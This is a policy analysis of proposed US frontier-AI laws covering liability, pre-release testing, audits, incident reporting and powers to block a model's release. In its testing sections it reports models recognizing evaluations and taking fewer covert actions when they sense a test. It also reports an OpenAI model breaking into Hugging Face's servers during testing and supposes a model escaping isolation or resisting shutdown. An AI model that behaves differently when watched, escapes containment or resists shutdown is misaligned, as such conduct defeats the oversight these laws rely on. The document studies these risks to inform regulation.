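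In practice, judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic. They often look at what other companies in the industry do. That is difficult here because the norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Following common practice also isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though many other tugs had none either.

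### The reasonable-care clause in SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write a duty of care for frontier AI in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their largest models from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance", which critics read as close to a guarantee.

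Under the final bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A court could have used them without settling on a probability of catastrophe, although it would still have needed some sense of how serious the risk was.

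Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, so the veto is little evidence of whether a duty of care would work. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no general duty of care. Wiener won a seat in the U.S. House in November 2026 with an agenda that, according to Crowell & Moring, includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

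### Publishing a plan or meeting a standard

SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer's framework doesn't include the $40 million isolation system, the developer can comply without it, even if its cost is small compared with the risk. Violations are easier to prove under this approach because a regulator can compare the company's conduct with its own framework. The FRONTIER Act also relies on published frameworks but adds independent audits and ongoing safety assessments, which make it harder for a company to rely on a weak one.

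Warner's September bill would give companies less discretion. It would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). If the board required the isolation system, every covered developer would have to install it, including one whose own estimates put the risk at 1 in a million. But no developer would have to install it if the board had not yet thought of it.

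When Cruz blocked the bill, he said it would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". A duty of care fits that preference fairly well, since judges have applied such duties for centuries. But in the version Reuters described, the commerce secretary would ask for the proof, so the department would still have considerable power.

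Standards can be flexible. Cantwell's framework would have NIST write them, and the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* supports that choice because NIST's guidance is usually voluntary and the agency keeps revising it. Cantwell seems to want something firmer. According to MeriTalk, independent audits would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models.

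### Paying for the damage

In a September op-ed, Hawley promised to make companies liable for their agents' actions "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion" and to make users liable for reckless deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it generally means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, whereas a company can be negligent without having noticed the risk.

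The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) on October 1, goes further than the op-ed in one respect. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put in place "reasonable safeguards" against hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. "Had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard. But the bill covers only hacking, so a developer whose model helped someone design a pathogen would not be liable under it. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also concerns harm by agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

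An older proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, covers many more kinds of harm. Dick Durbin (Democrat, Illinois) and Hawley introduced it in the Senate in 2025. It would make a developer liable for harm that resulted from a failure to use reasonable care in design. The person suing would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. "Design" includes unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the product, so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that it never intended them. But the alternative design must have been available when the developer sold or distributed the product, and that requirement is hard to apply to an unreleased model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

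The same bill would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Strict liability is attractive when the probability of harm is uncertain, because a court doesn't have to estimate it. The developer makes its own estimate and bears the cost if it is wrong.

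That works only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million. A company that cared only about money would not buy the $40 million isolation system, even though the expected loss to society is $100 million. Mandatory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers would still have to price the risk. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on insurance for nuclear accidents.

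### The case for a flexible duty

Supporters of a duty of care can argue for it in five steps:

1. Developers understand their models, and how to make them safer, better than Congress or an agency does.
2. Good safety practice changes faster than legislators or regulators can rewrite detailed rules.
3. A duty of reasonable care keeps up without new legislation, because what is reasonable depends on what developers know and which safeguards exist.
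4. Compensation is not enough for a catastrophe that kills large numbers of people or costs more than the company is worth, so the duty must apply before the harm.
5. Officials and judges can tell well enough whether a developer has met the duty.

The first premise is weaker than it was before 2026. In May an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to pause sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later tied the attack to OpenAI agents. Developers probably know more than regulators about their models, but don't always know what those models are doing. The second and third premises hold up better. Ohm defended the common law on similar grounds, calling it "flexible and adaptable". The fourth follows from the calculation for the $50 billion company.

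Most of the objections concern the fifth premise, and the first is that the duty is vague. A company that wants to obey the law cannot tell from the word "reasonable" whether it must buy the isolation system, and two honest officials could disagree. Congress could reduce the problem by listing factors, as SB 1047 did, or by linking the duty to published standards, as the AI LEAD Act does with product safety rules. Under that act, a product that breaks an applicable rule counts as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, while compliance helps the developer's case without deciding it. This approach would give companies more guidance and still leave them responsible for dangers that the rule-writers missed.

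Hindsight can also distort judgments about reasonable care, because a risk that looked remote before a disaster can seem obvious afterward. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group decided whether a city should pay for a flood precaution, and another, told that the city had skipped it and a flood had followed, decided whether the city was negligent. The second group was much more likely to find the city negligent than the first was to pay for the precaution. A review before release largely avoids this bias, which is an argument for the secretary's reported power. But the secretary might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because it has never happened.

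A vague duty could also favor large firms, which can afford lawyers and long safety files and whose practices may become the benchmark for others. In the September hearing, Hawley rejected proposals to give AI companies a role in writing the regulations, but a standard based on industry practice could give them one indirectly. This is less of a concern while the law covers only a few very rich companies. It would matter more to a start-up training its first frontier model, because the isolation system would cost it the same $40 million and negligence law does not generally excuse defendants who are short of money.

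Weak enforcement may be the most serious objection to the version Reuters described. If only the commerce secretary can demand proof, the duty will have little practical effect under a secretary who never asks. The secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Cruz's independent judges could restrain an overzealous secretary but could not open a case themselves. The AI LEAD Act avoids this dependence on the secretary by letting the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people all sue. But a developer might then have to satisfy many different ideas of what is reasonable, so a bill with that many enforcers would need a clearer definition of reasonable care than one that left enforcement to the secretary.

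## Testing, audits and incident reports

If the commerce secretary asked a developer for proof of reasonable care, the secretary would need a way to check the answer. The federal government now sees new models mainly because companies choose to show them. Most of the bills would require some form of access, but they differ on who does the testing and how early it starts, and a bad result would often lead only to advice.

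### The voluntary review

In early June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days. King & Spalding count the 30 days back from a planned release. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count them from the date a developer gives the model to "trusted partners". Developers often let selected customers use a model before the public can, so the government would see it earlier under the second reading. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for choosing and assessing the models.

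Outsiders have little basis for judging how well the review has worked. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House had sent draft standards to the leading laboratories by late July but had not published them. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for an explanation. In a release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner's office criticized the "opaque standards" for deciding when a model threatens national security.

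In June the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties had asked what legal authority it was using. A developer might reasonably prefer a statute with fixed dates to a voluntary review backed by such powers.

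CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. Recent figures for its staff and budget are scarce. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, along with higher pay for technical experts, Roll Call reported. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

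### Warner's timetable

Warner has proposed two schemes. His July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's security guidance.

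The July bill covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would work out how to measure that performance. Defining coverage by performance avoids the weaknesses of a computing threshold, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires the developer to submit it for testing.

His September bill would give its AI Safety Board access at least 45 days before release, Roll Call reported. Developers would also need safety plans and would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

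Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 1. Under the September bill, the board gets access by April 17, 45 days before release. On April 27, during the company's own tests, the model escapes its isolated environment and breaks into a supplier's servers. If the 30-day reporting period starts at the break-in, the company can wait until May 27 to report it, when the board has used 40 of its 45 days. If the break-in is an imminent threat to national security, the report is due on April 30. The company therefore has a strong incentive to classify the incident as an ordinary one.

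The board's standards would be enforceable, but it is unclear whether the board could postpone the release if the model failed to meet them. It is also unclear whether the 45 days would restart if the developer retrained the model in May to fix the fault. A restart may lead developers to put off useful repairs, but without one, the model that goes on sale may differ from the one the board examined.

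Under the July bill, the same developer gives the NSA access by May 11. Companies that run critical infrastructure can also test the model against their own systems in a secure environment. If a power company finds that the model can break into its control software, the NSA sends the developer guidance. The developer can ignore the guidance and release the model on June 1. King & Spalding point out that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over the results.

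A developer that skips the process gets a notice from the attorney general and has seven days to give the NSA access and withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawal works for a model the developer runs on its own computers, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

### The Energy Department program

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would start the process earlier, covering developers as soon as they take steps to begin a training run. The secretary of energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Department teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would then try to defeat the model's safeguards. The department already handles nuclear secrets and oversees laboratories that study weapons, so it is a plausible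 place for classified tests.

Suppose that in May the department's testers find that the model due out on June 1 can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. They send the developer a formal report that identifies the risk, and the program may recommend ways to contain it. The developer can still lawfully release the model on schedule, because the bill bans release only by developers that have not taken part in the program or have not supplied the requested material.

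If the developer had refused to hand over the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $1 million a day. Thirty days on the market would cost at least $30 million, compared with $3 million at the minimum rate in Warner's July bill. The total could be higher because withholding the weights is itself a violation, even before release. A very rich company might still decide to pay, although the bill sets no maximum.

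The program's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing, and then update the plan every year. The program would also develop options for superintelligence, including nationalization, but the bill gives the department no power to take over a company. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from a group concerned about superintelligence, argues that the bill is valuable largely because it would create an institution that later governance could build on. A much larger AI bill drafted by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office includes a program with the same section headings.

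### Licensed assessors and government auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private organizations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it releases a new model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments its safety framework requires. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their published frameworks, and send the government a summary of the risks from internal use of their models about every three months.

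Very large developers would face a stricter review. They would have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private assessor, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. A bad report would first lead to recommended corrections, and the bill includes a separate emergency power for the worst cases.

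The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is looser than Judge Hand's test. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion and has an expected catastrophic loss of $100 million, which a $40 million isolation system would eliminate. Hand's test requires the developer to buy the system, because it costs less than the loss it prevents. The Act's definition is met without it, because the benefits already exceed the expected loss.

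The assessments would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire an assessor until at least a year after the first suitable one got a license. If the rules took the full 180 days, no developer would have to hire one for at least about 18 months.

The three-senator draft would apparently use the commerce secretary's auditors instead, in line with Klobuchar's demand for government experts. No timetable for their visits is publicly known, whereas the FRONTIER Act's assessors would report at regular intervals regardless of who was commerce secretary.

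Cantwell's framework combines audits against federal standards before release with continuous testing by government and outside experts. Some tests would check that a system cannot modify itself to get around its safety controls, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. At a July hearing, Cantwell said the federal government should lead the testing, with help from the national laboratories and specialists in biodefense and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework would come closer than the Hawley-Blumenthal program to a test that a model can fail, but it is a set of principles and does not settle what happens to a developer that releases a model that failed.

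Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give private evaluators a similar role. They would register with the Commerce Department, review each covered developer regularly and report any of a specified list of imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Reporting what goes wrong

Testing before release cannot catch every failure. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, has argued that the government also needs incident reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not require such reports. It would let the Energy Department request information, but officials might not know what to request.

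Deadlines in other proposals vary widely. The comparison below includes California's law, as a California Assembly analysis describes it, and a bill on Pentagon suppliers from Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat, New York). The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* covers the senators' bill.

| Proposal or law | Who reports | Ordinary deadline | Urgent deadline |
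|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent threat |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Warner's September bill | Frontier developers | 30 days | 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Warner's July bill | Anyone who chooses to | None | None |
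| Banks-Gillibrand bill | AI suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts that meet a research-spending test | With each bid, then at least every 90 days | 72 hours for an acute national security risk |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers | None announced | None announced |

According to MeriTalk, developers would have to disclose material safety and security risks and give investigators the access they need after a serious incident, in addition to reporting the incidents on Cantwell's list, such as loss of control over agents.

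The Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would begin when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A developer that monitored its agents poorly could therefore take weeks to recognize an incident without missing the deadline. The bill partly addresses this by letting members of the public report incidents confidentially, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the government before the developer did.

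Congress would also have to define an incident clearly enough for companies to recognize one. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Even with a good definition, the number of reports would be hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a fall in reports might mean that models, or the companies running them, had become better at hiding failures.

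### What a test can show

A test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that it is safe. A tester who gets working instructions for a weapon has shown that the model can produce them, but if the tester fails, a more skilled one might still have succeeded, or someone might later add a tool that makes the model more capable.

Even a long run of good results leaves considerable doubt. If a model gives no dangerous answer in n independent trials, statisticians often use this rule for the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence:

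maximum failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, one million similar requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Testers would need about three million trials without a dangerous answer to lower the upper limit to one a day. That many trials may be impractical for a model that works for days on a single task.

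The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. More capable models may well do better.

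Recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware that they were being tested, and more when the researchers reduced that awareness. A model could therefore pass a test partly because it recognized the test.

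Access to a model's weights can help testers when the model recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the model behaved worse in some cases. Testers who can only send questions and read answers cannot try this. The technique is far from a complete solution, but it is a good argument for the deeper access in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill.

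Tests can also cause the incidents they are meant to prevent. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, presumably to learn what its models could do without them. Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Compulsory testing would bring in more testers, and giving them access to models would be of little use if they contained the models less securely than the developers do.

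### Delay and secrecy

The most obvious drawback of testing before release is delay. If a model would earn $10 million a day and the full 45 days were added to the developer's schedule, the developer would lose or postpone $450 million in revenue. If it already planned 30 days of testing and the board could work alongside it, the extra delay would be 15 days and the lost or postponed revenue $150 million. Users would wait too, including security teams that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software. Cruz has described AI development as a race with China, and from that point of view even a 15-day delay would be a real disadvantage.

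A testing deadline limits delays but can make the test less useful. The Institute for Security and Technology considered a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model but cannot block it, and the developer can release it if CAISI runs out of time. The requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. Congress could instead let testers request one short extension if they find a specific danger, which would leave most releases on schedule.

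Testing before release also misses the period when only the developer is using a model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was still an internal prototype, so a 45-day review before its release might have begun too late. Continuous assessment, as in the FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's framework, addresses that risk better and would not delay every release.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, because a thief who copies the weights of a frontier model gets most of what the developer spent billions to create, and every additional copy is another target. Copies held by the government could be stolen too. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals soon used some of them. For its yearly audits, the FRONTIER Act would let developers require reviewers to work on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking.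 This reduces the risk of theft, but an auditor who cannot take anything away may find it harder to repeat an analysis or get a second opinion. For the most sensitive tests, government staff could work on the developer's computers, with the results stored separately from the weights.

### Who is qualified, and who pays them

Government testers need skills that AI companies pay very well for. CAISI's 40 evaluations show that it can do the work, but not that it could examine every frontier model thoroughly and on a deadline. The companies' own experts know the models better, but a law that relied on them would let companies keep policing themselves, which it was meant to prevent. Advocacy groups made that argument in the September letter that ARI published, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The national laboratories could supply some of the missing expertise, particularly in biology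 and nuclear weapons, where some of the most important knowledge is classified.

Private assessors can expand capacity faster, but the developer usually pays them, so an assessor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from tying the fee to the result. Anthropic's draft would allow payment only if it did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Neither rule addresses the assessor's incentive to win repeat business. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system helps more, because an assessor can lose its license if it approves inadequate safeguards. It can keep the license if it identified the problem and the developer did not make the corrections it recommended.

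There is good evidence from another industry that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit do not choose or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

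Congress could copy much of that by charging developers a fee and letting the Commerce Department choose their assessors. Random assignment would help less in a field with only three or four qualified firms, and judging an AI safety framework is harder than repeating a smokestack reading. But a central fund and occasional repeat tests would be useful even with so few assessors, and also if the industry got the self-regulatory body that leading AI companies have proposed. King & Spalding compare that body to the one that oversees stockbrokers.

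## Who could stop a model, and how a court would review it

The strongest power under discussion in the Senate would let the federal government block the release of a model it considers unsafe. On September 11, Reuters reported that the negotiators "are aiming" to include this power in the three-senator draft, and that a company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The senators had not yet agreed on how much power the government would have, and they do not appear to have agreed since.

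The story is consistent with two different designs. It first says courts would be involved "if the U.S. government wants to block" a release, which suggests that officials would have to persuade a judge beforehand. Later, it describes companies that "challenge that decision", which suggests that officials would give the order and the company would then sue. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays a report by Punchbowl, says Anthropic objected in October to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction normally comes from a judge, so that phrase doesn't make clear which design is meant either.

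### If the agency acts first

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published provision for an agency order. Section 8 (text on LegiScan) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be partial, such as barring one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through distillation.

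The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. Within 10 days of receiving it, the developer can request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary chooses the hearing officer and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low standard of proof.

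To block the model for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding. The developer can sue only once the final order is issued, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the suit unless the judge suspends it. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never rule on whether the evidence justified the provisional order.

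The judge could overturn a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. The judge would review whether the secretary weighed the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and could not overturn the order just because they would have decided differently. Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983).

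Courts now defer much less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A judge would still defer to a well-supported finding that a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but would decide independently what "imminent" means. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model can give the advice, even if an attacker would need a year to use it. The developer could argue that the disaster itself must be near. The judge would choose the best reading, rather than accept the secretary's because it was reasonable. Congress could restore some flexibility by expressly authorizing the secretary to define the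 term.

At the hearing, the secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception there for classified material. The secretary might therefore have to get security clearances for some of the company's staff or leave that material out of the case. In court, judges can sometimes read classified evidence privately. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence.

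### If a judge has to approve

Anthropic asked in June for governments to have the power to stop dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge at the district court in Washington to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Antitrust officials similarly need a federal judge's order, normally, to stop a merger that the companies refuse to abandon.

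In this design, the government has to make its case before the model is blocked. A party seeking a preliminary injunction must usually show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of harms favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet this test like other litigants unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Unless an AI bill clearly set a different test, a judge would probably examine the government's evidence more skeptically than in a suit against an emergency order.

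The government would have to prove that a material risk exists, but not that a disaster is more likely than not. For example, if the law treats a 2 percent chance of a pandemic as a material risk, the government would only have to prove that 2 percent chance.

Courts can also act quickly. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and in an emergency can do so before hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time while preparing a fuller hearing.

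Secrecy is a bigger problem here because the government would be asking a court to restrict a company based on evidence the company might not see. The Classified Information Procedures Act applies only to criminal cases, so Congress would probably want to write a procedure for these suits, perhaps with security-cleared lawyers for the developer. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied only on the public record. Doing so may be difficult in a case about a pathogen. The developer could reproduce the model's answers itself, but an official explanation of why one answer is dangerous might reveal which step in making a weapon is hardest.

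### A model ten days from release

Suppose government testers find that a model due for release in ten days appears to help users grow a dangerous virus. The developer replies that the same advice is in textbooks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might give the developer three days to fix the problem and then serve a provisional order on day 3. The order would block the release, although the secretary could allow a version that refuses questions about biology. If the developer requests a hearing on day 4, the secretary has until day 34 to decide. If the secretary upholds the order that day, a final order must follow within seven days, by day 41. The developer might therefore have to wait until 31 days after the planned release to challenge the evidence in court. The final order could last until day 131 without renewal.

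If a judge has to approve, government lawyers might file on day 3 with sworn statements from the testers. The judge could hear both sides on day 5 and issue a restraining order that lasts until day 19, or day 33 with an extension. In the meantime, experts can testify about the textbooks. But if the judge refuses the order, the developer can release the model on day 10. If it publishes the weights, the government cannot get the copies back even if it later wins the case.

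The designs also differ in how much doubt they allow. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the model's advice goes beyond what the textbooks contain. The judge would probably uphold an emergency order, because a reasonable secretary could have believed the testers, but would probably deny a request for an injunction, because the government is more likely than not to lose on that point.

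Congress could combine the two designs by letting the secretary block a model for ten days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. In the example, an order served on day 3 would last until day 13, past the planned release, and the developer would be before a judge within ten days instead of waiting up to 38. This seems better than either design alone because it would prevent an irreversible release without letting one official keep a model off the market for six weeks before a court looked at the evidence.

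### The other published powers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) could not be used against the pathogen model before its release. The secretary of homeland security can give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", and failures during structured testing don't count. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors described a broader power, under which orders would apply to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

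The bill covers incidents in which a system resists a lawful shutdown or hides its actions from monitors, or in which its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The secretary could then order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, apparently without asking the secretary first. The FRONTIER Act would make a developer wait much longer to sue.

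Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to use the switch, A News reported. That addresses the fear of government abuse, but a company would lose revenue by shutting down its own product.

The Sanders-Casar bill would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Under the House bills, by contrast, a developer may proceed until an official intervenes. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that violated or evaded the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

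The pathogen model would probably stay off the market regardless of what the testers found, provided it counted as advanced AI, a term the sponsors' summary does not define. Staffing an agency and writing its rules could easily take more than a year. The sponsors defend the pause partly by citing the companies' own promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its systems became too dangerous to operate safely and safeguards were missing.

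| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Congress, then a new agency |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | None for the pause; superintelligence for the ban |
| What stops | Development, release or internal use | Operation of the system or access to it | Development and deployment |
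| How long | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit | Pause until the agency has rules; permanent ban |
| Court review | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, within 60 days of the order | No special procedure in the sponsors' summary |
| Highest penalty | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million per day | Corporate death penalty; 20 years in prison |

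A company could normally sue over the new agency's decisions under general administrative law. But it could contest the pause itself only by challenging the statute, probably on constitutional grounds.

### Cruz's independent judges

Cruz objected that Warner's September bill would give too much authority to the AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges", Roll Call reported. There is a good case for that. Federal judges serve for life, so neither a president nor a company can remove them for an unwelcome ruling, whereas the president can fire the commerce secretary for an unwelcome decision. Judges also hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can check.

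Under both designs, a judge eventually reviews the company's case. The important difference is whether its model stays on the market while the judge decides, and Cruz's phrase is unclear on this point. His worry about concentrated authority fits best with requiring a judge's approval before a model can be stopped.

The arguments for letting an agency decide are speed and expertise. A judge must wait for someone to bring a case and would then have a few days to learn enough virology to choose between opposing experts. An agency that tests many models can compare them and may notice a danger before anyone thinks of suing. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash, without first going to court.

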